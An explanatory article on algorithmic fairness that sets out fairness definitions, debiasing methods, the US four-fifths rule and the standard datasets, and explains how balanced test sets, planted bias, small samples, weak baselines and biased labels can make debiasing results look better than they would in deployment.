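# Do debiasing results on curated datasets hold in deployment, and how can fairness be tested before a model is released?

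## Fairness definitions, debiasing methods and curated datasets

Employers, banks and courts use machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from past examples, to help decide whom to interview, lend to or release. A model's results can differ between groups of people. For example, it may reject more women than men, or wrongly flag more Black defendants than white ones as likely to reoffend. A debiasing method is any change to a model's data, training, outputs, prompts or internal activations that aims to reduce such differences. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) write in *BiMi Sheets* that hundreds of these methods have been proposed over the past 15 years.

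Researchers test most of these methods on curated datasets, which are data selected, cleaned, balanced or written for research or testing, but an employer or a bank uses them on anyone who applies for a job or a loan. A small example with round numbers shows what a method can achieve in either setting.

### One screening tool, two groups of applicants

Suppose an employer uses a tool to decide which applicants to interview. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified for the job. The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is therefore 0.5 in both groups. The tool selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from group A, but only 300 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants from group B. The developer then applies a debiasing method, after which the tool selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from group B as well.

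| | Group A | Group B before debiasing | Group B after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Unqualified, selected | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| Selection rate (selected ÷ all applicants) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Impact ratio (selection rate ÷ highest group's rate) | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
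| True positive rate (qualified selected ÷ all qualified) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (unqualified selected ÷ all unqualified) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The four counts at the top make up a confusion matrix, and every common measure of group fairness is calculated from them. Before debiasing, a qualified person had a 60% chance of selection in group B, compared with 80% in group A. People selected from group B were slightly more likely to be qualified than those selected from group A (86% compared with 80%), as one would expect if the tool applied a stricter standard to group B.

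The example generously assumes that everyone's true qualification is known. In practice, someone has to record it and may record it wrongly. The example also assumes that the employer can take 1,000 people forward instead of 850. If the number of interviews were fixed, each extra selection from group B would displace someone from group A.

### What counts as fair

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing debiasing methods, sets out the usual fairness definitions in a common notation. Here, S is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if qualified) and Ŷ is the model's decision (1 if selected). P(Ŷ=1 | S=A) is the probability that a member of group A is selected.

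Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B)

The definition ignores who is qualified. Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable decision, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=B)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who do not merit it, so that false positive rates match too:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=B), for y = 0 and y = 1

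Predictive parity turns the conditioning round. It starts from the people selected and requires that an equal share of them in each group turn out positive:

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=A) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=B)

Researchers usually report the gap between the two sides rather than require exact equality, and they say a method "closes the gap" when it brings the gap close to zero. In the example, the demographic parity gap falls from 0.15 to 0 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.20 to 0.

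After debiasing, the tool meets all four definitions at once. It can do so because the base rates are equal; where base rates differ, the definitions generally conflict. Even with equal base rates, meeting one definition does not guarantee meeting the others. Suppose the debiased tool had instead selected 360 qualified and 140 unqualified people from group B. The selection rate would still be 0.50 and the impact ratio 1.0, but the true positive rate would be 0.72, against 0.80 in group A, and the false positive rate 0.28, against 0.20. A developer who published only the impact ratio would report the same figure for both versions of the tool, though the second would reject 40 more qualified people in group B.

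### The four-fifths rule

US regulators use the impact ratio as a rule of thumb. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). In the example, group B would need at least 400 selections to meet this threshold, but the original tool selects only 350.

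The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When numbers are small, a single selection can change the ratio considerably. If a firm selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

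Some vendors of hiring software have adopted the four-fifths rule as their own standard. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, read the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Three named the rule. For another eight, the researchers could record only that the site mentioned bias. They warned that formal definitions had, paradoxically, made vague claims about "de-biasing" more credible. They could see only what the companies published, so some companies may have tested more than they disclosed.

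The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department issued an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. The guidelines were still in effect on that date. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed them from its own hiring regulations. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive portions, effective January 2027.

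Employers still have reason to run the calculation. In 1991, Congress wrote a procedure for disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and an agency's opinion does not repeal a statute. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautioned that the opinion did not mean employers could stop monitoring selection tools. Fairness researchers use the same ratio, which they call the "p-rule", without reference to US law.

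### How debiasing methods work

Surveys classify debiasing methods by whether they intervene before training (pre-processing), during it (in-processing) or after it (post-processing). Methods for language models also include prompting and editing activations, which fit this scheme less neatly. It helps to identify each method's inputs and outputs.

**Resampling and reweighting.** A labelled dataset goes in, and an altered dataset comes out, on which the developer can train any model. Reweighting gives every record a weight that depends on its group a and its recorded outcome y:

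weight = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is how common it would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose the tool learned from 2,000 past decisions in which managers approved 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B. Half the records belong to group B and 42.5% of all records are approvals, but approved members of group B make up only 17.5%. Each of them gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.425 / 0.175, or about 1.21. Approved members of group A get 0.85. After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 425 approvals, so the training data no longer contain a link between group and approval. Resampling achieves the same balance by copying some records and dropping others.

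If the records had held true qualifications, with 500 qualified people in each group, every weight would equal 1 and reweighting would change nothing. Reweighting removes a correlation in the records, so it will not fix a tool that assesses group B badly for some other reason, such as an application form that captures their experience poorly.

Pre-processing is also the family of methods that developers use most. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of public code on GitHub, found it in 37.9% of the projects studied, against 17.2% for post-processing. Pre-processing works with any model, but according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), it often comes without strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose.

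**Constraints and adversaries in training.** The data, the group labels and a chosen fairness definition go in, and a differently trained model comes out. In the simplest version the developer adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × fairness gap

A larger λ narrows the gap but usually lowers accuracy. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) describes another method, exponentiated gradient reduction, which breaks the problem into a series of ordinary training runs that penalize some mistakes more than others. If the model keeps rejecting qualified people from group B, the next run increases the penalty for that mistake.

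Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts the outcome, and the other, the adversary, predicts the person's group from the first model's output. The first model is trained to predict accurately while preventing the adversary from identifying the group. In 45,079 experiments on methods that reduce bias during training, Han and colleagues found that a setting such as λ generally controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, except in adversarial debiasing.

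**Group thresholds after training** use a finished model's scores and each person's group to make new decisions. Suppose the tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and selects everyone above 60. Lowering the cutoff for group B until it yields 500 selections produces demographic parity without retraining. Whether those 500 include 400 qualified people or only 360 depends on how well the scores rank people within group B, and no cutoff can improve that ranking. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) describes a well-known technique for meeting equalized odds, which solves a small optimisation problem and then applies partly random decision rules. As a result, some people near the cutoff are selected or rejected at random.

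Group thresholds require data on each person's group at the moment of decision, whereas methods that act during training do not. This difference matters legally in US hiring because, as Raghavan and colleagues note, Title VII forbids employers from explicitly treating candidates differently by race or sex. Openly using separate cutoffs is hard to reconcile with that rule.

**Instructions in a prompt.** When the screening tool is a language model, the developer can include an instruction to disregard race and gender with each application. This doesn't change the model itself. The instruction isn't mathematically tied to any fairness definition, so developers can only tell whether it had an effect by measuring the results.

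**Edits to activations.** A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer until it produces an answer. By comparing the activations for texts that differ only in, for example, the applicant's name, researchers can find a direction v in the space of activations that tracks gender or race. The edit removes the part of the activation h that lies along that direction, replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. The later layers then compute the answer from activations that carry less information about the group. The size of the reduction depends on whether a single direction, found on one set of texts, captures how the model represents the trait in other texts.

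### The standard datasets

Researchers favour a few datasets for testing debiasing methods. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and found 226 datasets in use. More than 100 appeared in only one article. Nine appeared in ten or more, and three of those were especially common.

| Dataset | Who is in it | What the model predicts | Articles using it |
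|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Respondents to the US Current Population Survey of March 1994 | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 118 |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk assessment tool scored in 2013–2014 | Whether police arrest the person again within two years | 81 |
| German Credit | 1,000 people to whom a bank in southern Germany lent money in 1973–1975 | Whether the borrower paid every instalment on time | 35 |

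*Bias in Bios* (Bios) serves a similar purpose for text. It contains short online biographies, from which models predict each person's occupation, and researchers use it to compare the results for women and men.

Each dataset reflects the choices of the people who compiled it. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from the census files and donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a general test for learning algorithms. COMPAS comes from an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which matched court, jail and prison records to the scores of a commercial tool. The makers of German Credit included extra bad loans to bring the two outcomes closer to balance. Later users curate the data further. Adult has 48,842 people as published and 45,222 after one common round of cleaning, according to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Two papers that report results on COMPAS may not have used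 the same data, since *Algorithmic Fairness* gives 6,167 people, Han and colleagues use 6,172, and *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists 18,610 records.

These datasets are popular for sensible reasons. They record real people and include sex, race or age, though nobody can reliably recover sex from German Credit. Their base rates also differ between groups, so an ordinary model shows a gap for a debiasing method to close. Han and colleagues measured such gaps before any debiasing. On Adult, the model predicted a high income for one sex at about a third of the rate for the other. On COMPAS, true positive rates differed by 20 percentage points between racial groups. Han and colleagues found almost no gap on some newer census datasets and advised against using them to study fairness. That advice is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means the standard tests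 favour cases where the problem is large and easy to see.

Researchers also use the same datasets out of habit. Fabris and colleagues trace the status of the three leading datasets to their use in early and influential work, which gave every later author an incentive to use them too. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists many papers that use Adult, including those that introduced reweighting, exponentiated gradient reduction and a leading form of adversarial debiasing. A newcomer who wants to beat these methods naturally starts with the same data. Software makes reuse even easier. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) notes that AIF360, a free toolkit from IBM, packages popular datasets together with debiasing methods and fairness metrics.

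Results from different papers can be hard to compare even when they use the same dataset. Han and colleagues collected the accuracy that five papers reported on the Adult dataset and found that it ranged from about 0.68 to 0.85. They attribute this spread to differences in how each team prepared and split the data. A method's apparent gain can easily be smaller than the spread.

### From a closed gap to a claim about use

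Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the example come from a curated dataset, and the developer reports that debiasing raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 1.0. This shows that one method, applied to one model with one decision rule, equalised selection rates among those 2,000 applicants.

The employer who buys the tool needs to know how it will treat the next 2,000 applicants, who may live in another region, apply in another year and send CVs that nobody has cleaned. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on the three leading datasets. Defrance and colleagues note that a method that suits one context may not suit another, a difficulty known as the "portability trap".

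Despite both warnings, a debiasing method may still work in deployment, and a test on imperfect data is better than no test. But inferring fairness in deployment from a closed gap on a curated dataset requires that the test records resemble the people the tool will assess, that the recorded outcomes reflect what those people merit, and that the tool receives the same kind of input and applies the same decision rule as it did in the test. Any of these conditions can fail while the published impact ratio stays at 1.0.

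## How the make-up of a benchmark flatters a debiasing method

Researchers who build a benchmark for debiasing methods choose how many people from each group to include, how strong the bias is, how often to repeat the experiment and which rival methods to test. Several common choices make a method look better than it would in use, though researchers usually have sensible reasons for them.

### Balanced test sets

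Many researchers test on equal numbers of people from every combination of group and outcome, for example as many high-earning women as high-earning men, and as many low earners as high earners. Few real populations look like that. The effect on the score follows from how a group's selection rate arises:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose a tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. In a balanced test, where both base rates are 0.5, it selects half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If instead 30% of group A and 10% of group B are qualified, the same tool selects 38% of group A and 26% of group B, and the impact ratio drops to 0.68, well below four-fifths. The gap does not appear in the balanced test because the base rates there are equal.

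Balancing should not affect equal opportunity or equalized odds in this way. True and false positive rates are each calculated among people with the same outcome, so adding or removing such people at random changes only the precision of the estimate. A balanced test set can therefore make a method look better on demographic parity than it is, while still giving sound estimates of its error rates.

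In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on Adult. They turned each record into text and asked GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to predict whether the person had a high income. Eight debiasing methods varied the 16 solved examples in the prompt, for instance by taking half from the disadvantaged group or flipping some labels. The baseline gave no examples. For each protected trait, sex and race, they ran all nine conditions three times on 512 balanced test cases and three times on 512 cases drawn at random.

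Across the eight methods, the average demographic parity gap was 138% larger on the random cases than on the balanced ones, rising from 0.065 to 0.150 for sex and from 0.042 to 0.106 for race. The equal opportunity gap rose by 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that balanced tests explain much of the praise that debiasing with language models had received.

The demographic parity result is solid. The main part of the study used a much larger natural test set, a fifth of the data, and found almost the same gaps (0.154 and 0.106). The rise in the equal opportunity gap is probably noise. It came entirely from race, where the gap averaged 0.16 on the random cases but only 0.07 on the larger natural test set, about the same as on the balanced cases. A random draw of 512 people from Adult includes a few dozen from the smaller racial group, of whom perhaps ten are high earners, so a single changed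 prediction can move that group's true positive rate by ten percentage points. Researchers also record these gaps as absolute values, so the noise raises the average instead of cancelling out.

The small numbers are also the best argument for balancing, because a balanced test with 128 people in every combination of group and outcome measures a small group's error rates far more precisely than a random sample of the same size. A developer can reasonably take error rates from balanced data, as long as the selection rates and the impact ratio come from data with natural proportions.

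### Planted bias

Researchers who work on images and text often build the bias into the dataset themselves. In one common benchmark, nearly all the training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can score well in training by recognising the water instead of the bird. This link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. A debiasing method succeeds if the model still recognises waterbirds on land.

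Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared planted bias with the bias in data that nobody had rigged. They first measured how strongly each feature points to an outcome. If S is the background and Y the type of bird, the magnitude of the bias for a background a is

magnitude(a) = Σ P(Y=y) log [P(Y=y) / P(Y=y | S=a)], summed over all outcomes y

The magnitude is zero when the background carries no information about the bird. Suppose half of all pictures show waterbirds. The magnitude is about 0.83 if 95% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, but only 0.02 if 60% do. Kuang and colleagues defined prevalence as the share of records that contain any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

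With the threshold at 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in the existing benchmarks, meaning that every record contained a strongly misleading feature. Prevalence was 0.15 in COMPAS, where they looked at race and risk level, and 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards are associated with men. COCO shows why real bias tends to affect only some records. A skateboard makes it more likely that the person in the picture is male, but most pictures contain no skateboard, and its absence barely changes that likelihood. Kuang and colleagues prove that high prevalence requires the misleading feature and the outcome each to appear in about half of the records. The builder of a benchmark can arrange that, but there is no particular reason to expect it in other data.

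They then tested four debiasing methods designed for data in which the bias is unlabelled. These methods first train an auxiliary model, assuming that it will learn the bias because the bias is easier to learn than the real task. They then train the main model with extra weight on the records that the auxiliary model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set of handwritten digits, after training on digits whose colours were linked to their values in different ways.

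| Bias in the training data | Plain model | Four debiasing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every record | 53% | 65–69% |
| Strong, in a few records | 90% | 63–82% |
| Weak, in a few records | 92% | 70–84% |
| None | 94% | 70–84% |

The methods helped only in the first row, the kind of data researchers usually test them on. When most records contain no misleading feature, the auxiliary model learns the real task from them and classifies them correctly. The main model then gives those records little weight and loses much of its useful training data. Kuang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by scrambling the auxiliary model's input pictures so that it could not learn the digits' shapes. With this change, one method's score on the unbiased data rose from 70% to 93%.

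These results measure accuracy on coloured digits, so they may not apply to hiring or lending. Results on less artificial data were mixed. A similar method, JTT, raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 46% to 73% on photographs of celebrities and from 51% to 59% on online comments, but lowered it from 76% to 73% on a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences. A method given the group labels did better than JTT on all three. The main weakness therefore seems to be having to guess what the bias is. Reweighting, which uses known groups, would have left the unbiased data unchanged.

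Planted bias is useful because it lets researchers change one thing at a time. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues built a dataset of digits in which even numbers stand for eligible people and a blue background for the disadvantaged group. They trained about 3,000 models on versions of it and on the Adult dataset. In both datasets, the models became less fair when the disadvantaged group shrank, and less fair still when group membership was correlated with eligibility.

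A small group can cause trouble because it makes up a small share of the data or because it has few members, and the two causes are hard to separate in a fixed real dataset. Reddy and colleagues kept the blue group at 0.1% of the data and made the whole dataset up to 1,000 times larger. One of the stronger debiasing methods improved as the group gained members, though not to the level it had reached on balanced data. An ordinary network barely improved. So even if the proportions stay the same, collecting more data may help one model and do little for another, which experiments on Adult alone could not have shown.

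A method that cannot remove a bias that researchers have planted and labelled is unlikely to cope with a subtler one. But a failure means less when the test is extreme. Reddy and colleagues deliberately tested methods until they failed, in one case with 25 blue training images against 24,975 red ones, and a method that fails there could still work for a group with several thousand examples. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the methods that Kuang and colleagues tested passed when the planted bias was strong but did harm when it was weak or absent.

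### Too few splits and too few models

A researcher with a single dataset usually trains the model on one part and tests it on the rest. Another random split would give a somewhat different result. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) measured this variation by repeating an experiment over 100 splits on each of nine datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They tested reweighting, the technique for equalized odds that alters decisions after training, and a more general technique of their own that can target any of the usual definitions of fairness.

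None of the three methods reliably made the models fairer on new data. In four experiments, including the one on Adult, no method reached full fairness. In nearly all of them the results varied widely, and on many splits the debiased model was less fair than the original. A researcher who by chance got a favourable split could have published a paper reporting that the same method worked on the same data.

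Some of these failures have a simpler explanation, which is that reweighting aims at demographic parity and none of the nine experiments measured it. Most measured predictive parity or a similar measure for the people the model rejects. This mismatch does not explain the large differences between splits, or the poor results of the technique that did target the measure being scored.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter with a theorem. Recall that methods which act during training often minimise prediction error plus a weighted fairness gap. When a developer calculates this total from n records, the fairness part adds to its variance. For a simple gap between two rates, the added term is

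w² (σ²_A / π_A + σ²_B / π_B) / n

Here w is the weight on fairness, π is each group's share of the data, and σ² is how much the relevant decisions vary within the group. A heavier weight on fairness increases the variance, and so does a smaller group, because π is in the denominator.

If a benchmark has 1,000 people in each of two groups and half of each group is selected, the measured gap in selection rates has a typical error of 2.2 percentage points. With 1,900 people in one group and 100 in the other, the typical error is 5.1 points. An accuracy of 80%, measured on the same 2,000 people, has a typical error of 0.9 points however they are divided between the groups. Agrawal and colleagues also found that fairness estimates were usually about ten times as uncertain as accuracy estimates. In a simulation with 20,000 records, the uncertainty in fairness grew steeply as one group became rare.

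The theorem describes noise in the score of a given model, but a debiasing method uses that score to decide which model to produce. The method therefore partly fits chance patterns in the training data, and the fairness gained from those patterns disappears on new people. Agrawal and colleagues suggest debiasing at less than full strength. With reweighting, for example, a record that would get a weight of 1.21 might get 1.10 instead. Partial treatment gave fairer models than full treatment in 12 of their 27 combinations of experiment and method, so it is worth trying but is not a general remedy.

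The same noise affects individual decisions. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 random resamples of a dataset's training records, trained a model on each and counted how often the models agreed about the same person. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, the self-consistency for that person is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The agreement score equals 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they divide evenly. For nearly a quarter of the test cases in COMPAS, it was about 0.5. Whether the model predicted that such a person would reoffend was effectively random, because it depended on which records had gone into training. Yet the average gaps between racial groups were small. Two models with equally small gaps can therefore disagree about many defendants. Predictions on Adult were much more stable, though less so for men than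 for women.

Cooper and colleagues argue that, after accounting for this arbitrariness, most standard benchmarks are close to fair before any debiasing. If they are right, many published methods have been closing gaps that were largely due to chance. But Han and colleagues measured a 20-point racial gap in true positive rates on COMPAS, averaged over ten runs with different splits. The standard deviation was only 4 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The two teams prepared the data differently and trained different kinds of model, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, the size of the gap a method has to close depends partly on how researchers set up the experiment, and an estimate from one model is weak evidence.

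Random choices in training, such as the model's starting values, also affect the results. Reddy and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and found that almost every type was unstable in at least some experiments. They also used the test results to choose the best settings for each measure. They disclose this, and it suited their aim of showing that bias remained even under the most favourable conditions. In a paper that promotes a new method, the same practice would exaggerate the gain. The best fairness score and the best accuracy might also come from two different models, when a developer can release only one.

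### Weak baselines and narrow conditions

A reported improvement also depends on the choice of baselines. According to Defrance and colleagues, researchers often compare new methods with a small, established set, most of them from 2016 to 2019. When Han and colleagues tested methods using the same data preparation, a penalty called HSIC, which discourages any statistical dependence between predictions and group, gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. Few earlier papers had used it as a baseline. HSIC did less well on images, but a new method that beats only the usual baselines may still be worse than HSIC.

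Work on language models has a similar problem. Li and colleagues note that recent papers on debiasing through prompts did not compare their methods with traditional ones. In their comparison on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, the traditional methods left demographic parity gaps 48% smaller on average and were also more accurate. The traditional methods still did better when they repeated the comparison on Adult with four larger models, including GPT-5.

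Sometimes the missing baseline is a model given the same training without the debiasing step. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a procedure for removing stereotypes and uneven representation from text, and it worked on the text itself. The researchers then fine-tuned existing language models, or trained them further, on the debiased text. The resulting models could look less biased than the originals, but the benefit was inconsistent when they were compared with models fine-tuned without debiasing. Much of the apparent improvement may come from fine-tuning itself, and a comparison of only "before" and "after" does not separate that effect from the effect of debiasing.

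A narrow test can also miss harm outside the trait it measures. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten language models and measured bias related to gender, race, religion and profession. Methods aimed at one of these often changed bias in the others, sometimes for the worse. A developer who debiased for gender and tested only for gender would have missed those changes. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) also points out that most debiasing studies compare the probabilities a model assigns to biased and unbiased text, whereas users see only its answers.

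In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, a separate team (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested how far conclusions about debiasing text classifiers depend on the training data. They compared eight debiasing methods on two popular datasets, Moji and Bios, varying how common each outcome was in the training data and how closely it was tied to group. Moji contains tweets in African American English and Standard American English, which a model has to classify as happy or sad. Bios, the set of online biographies, covers 28 occupations.

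Most of the methods performed about equally well on the standard version of Moji, which has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. When one mood became much more common, most of them performed worse, but reweighting still performed well, as did a method that penalises differences in error between groups and between outcomes. On Bios, adversarial methods did best when the researchers varied only the link between gender and occupation. A method that repeatedly removes group information from the model's internal representation was among the least robust on Moji but performed best on a third task, predicting how positive a Facebook post is.

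Han, Shen and colleagues conclude that the standard datasets alone don't support general conclusions about a method. Their study measures fairness only by equal opportunity and keeps the test data fixed, so it may understate how much the rankings would change in deployment. With little effort, a developer can vary the proportions in the training data and check whether the preferred method still performs best.

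Some datasets are poor tests because their gaps are tiny or unstable. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, that Han and colleagues measured before any debiasing. Each figure is the mean of ten runs, with its standard deviation.

| Dataset and trait | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Verdict of Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | Suitable |
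| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | Suitable |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | Gap exists but is unstable |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 | Gap exists but is unstable |
| KDD Census income, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | Unsuitable |
| Newer census data on employment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | Unsuitable |

German Credit comes out worst of the three leading datasets. It has only 1,000 people, and the gap between the sexes varies so much from run to run that a method could appear to halve it by luck. COMPAS has large average gaps in this test, but work by Cooper and colleagues suggests that many of the individual predictions behind such averages are arbitrary. Adult is the steadiest, at least on demographic parity, but its records date from 1994, and a balanced version makes selection rates look more equal than they are. All three rely on recorded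 outcomes that may reflect unfair treatment.

A benchmark made up only of clearly biased datasets also can't show whether a method harms models that were unbiased to begin with. Kuang and colleagues found that some methods seriously damaged models trained on unbiased data. An employer could cause this damage unknowingly, because employers often don't know in advance whether a tool is biased.

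## Test labels that carry the bias being removed

An error-rate test compares a model's decisions with recorded outcomes and treats those outcomes as the truth. In hiring, they are often somebody's opinion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a screening model to predict employees' performance reviews and then checks the model's fairness against the same reviews. If managers mark one group down unfairly, the test will count fewer errors for a model that copies them than for a fairer one. When the outcomes used as the truth already reflect unfair treatment, the problem is called label bias.

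### How 40 labels can triple a gap

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a model that screens younger and older applicants for interview callbacks. The records show 100 people in each group whom employers turned down. The model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, so the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.20, a gap of 0.10.

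Now suppose the employers discriminated by age. They called back 20 younger applicants who did not deserve a callback and turned down 20 older applicants who did. The model selected 15 people from each group of 20.

| | Younger, as recorded | Older, as recorded | Younger, corrected | Older, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not merit a callback | 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Of these, selected by the model | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
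| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |

Correcting the 40 labels raises the gap to 0.3125, although the model's decisions are the same as before.

The result depends heavily on how many of the 40 mislabelled people the model selected. If it had selected none of them, both corrected rates would be 0.25 and the gap would disappear; if it had selected all of them, the gap would be 0.42. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) prove that correcting the labels of people wrongly recorded as negative changes a group's false positive rate only if the model selected those people at a rate different from the group's recorded false positive rate. A model trained on biased decisions probably would select many of the wrongly favoured younger applicants, because it has learned the same preference. It is less obvious that it would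 select 15 of the 20 older applicants whom employers wrongly rejected. If it selected only four of those 20, in line with the older group's recorded rate, the corrected gap would be 0.175.

### An audit study as test data

To correct labels, a tester has to know what fair outcomes would have looked like. A company's past applications are a convenience sample (data that happened to be available) and rarely show this. Younger applicants may have had more callbacks because of discrimination or because they were better qualified. The sample may also have selection bias, meaning that the people in it differ systematically from those the test is supposed to describe.

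An audit study avoids both problems by using fictional applicants. Researchers send employers matched applications that differ, on average, only in a protected trait, and compare the responses. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to labour economists who compared white-sounding and Black-sounding names, a technique now also used on language models. Since researchers make the groups equally qualified, fair employers would call them back at equal rates, and any difference beyond chance is label bias.

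Sariola and colleagues used Neumark, Burn and Button's (2019) audit study of age discrimination, in which the researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The fictitious applicants sought work in retail sales, administration, cleaning or security. Employers called back middle-aged applicants (49–51) 18% less often than young ones (29–31), and the oldest (64–66) 35% less often. Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups, which gave callback rates of 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones.

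They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network to imitate the employers. Each model selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, to match the overall callback rate. The researchers compared two ways of treating the training data.

The first was a common form of resampling. The researchers randomly deleted older applicants without a callback, roughly three in ten of them, until the two callback rates matched. The second was to repair individual labels. For this, they trained a random forest and had it predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one:

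estimated effect of age = P(callback | same résumé, younger) − P(callback | same résumé, older)

The repair cancels a callback for the younger applicant whom age seems to have helped most, grants one to an older applicant, and repeats this until the two groups' callback rates are equal. The researchers could apply it to the training data, the test data or both. The table shows the random forest's gap in false positive rates. A positive gap means the model wrongly selects younger applicants more often than older ones, which Sariola and colleagues read as discrimination against older people. For the last column, they doubled the employers' discrimination in the data by removing some older applicants with callbacks.

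| Training data | Test labels | Gap | Gap with discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | +0.038 | – |
| Resampled | Original | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Resampled | Repaired | +0.042 | +0.133 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +0.017 | +0.049 |

On the original labels, resampling seems to have overcorrected, leaving a slight preference for older applicants. On the repaired labels, it leaves a gap about as large as the untreated model's gap on the original labels. The paper's headline figure of roughly 10% comes from the resampled neural network, which had a gap of +0.095 on repaired labels. Training on repaired labels cut the random forest's gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, and lowered its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks applicants, by about one percentage point.

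Resampling can fail because it corrects only the average callback rate. Deleting rejected older applicants at random raises the callback rate among those who remain, but it does not give a callback to anyone who wrongly missed one. Correcting the average might be enough if employers discriminated equally against all older applicants. But Sariola and colleagues note that the original audit found twice as much age discrimination against women as against men in retail sales, and equalising the overall rates leaves such differences in the data.

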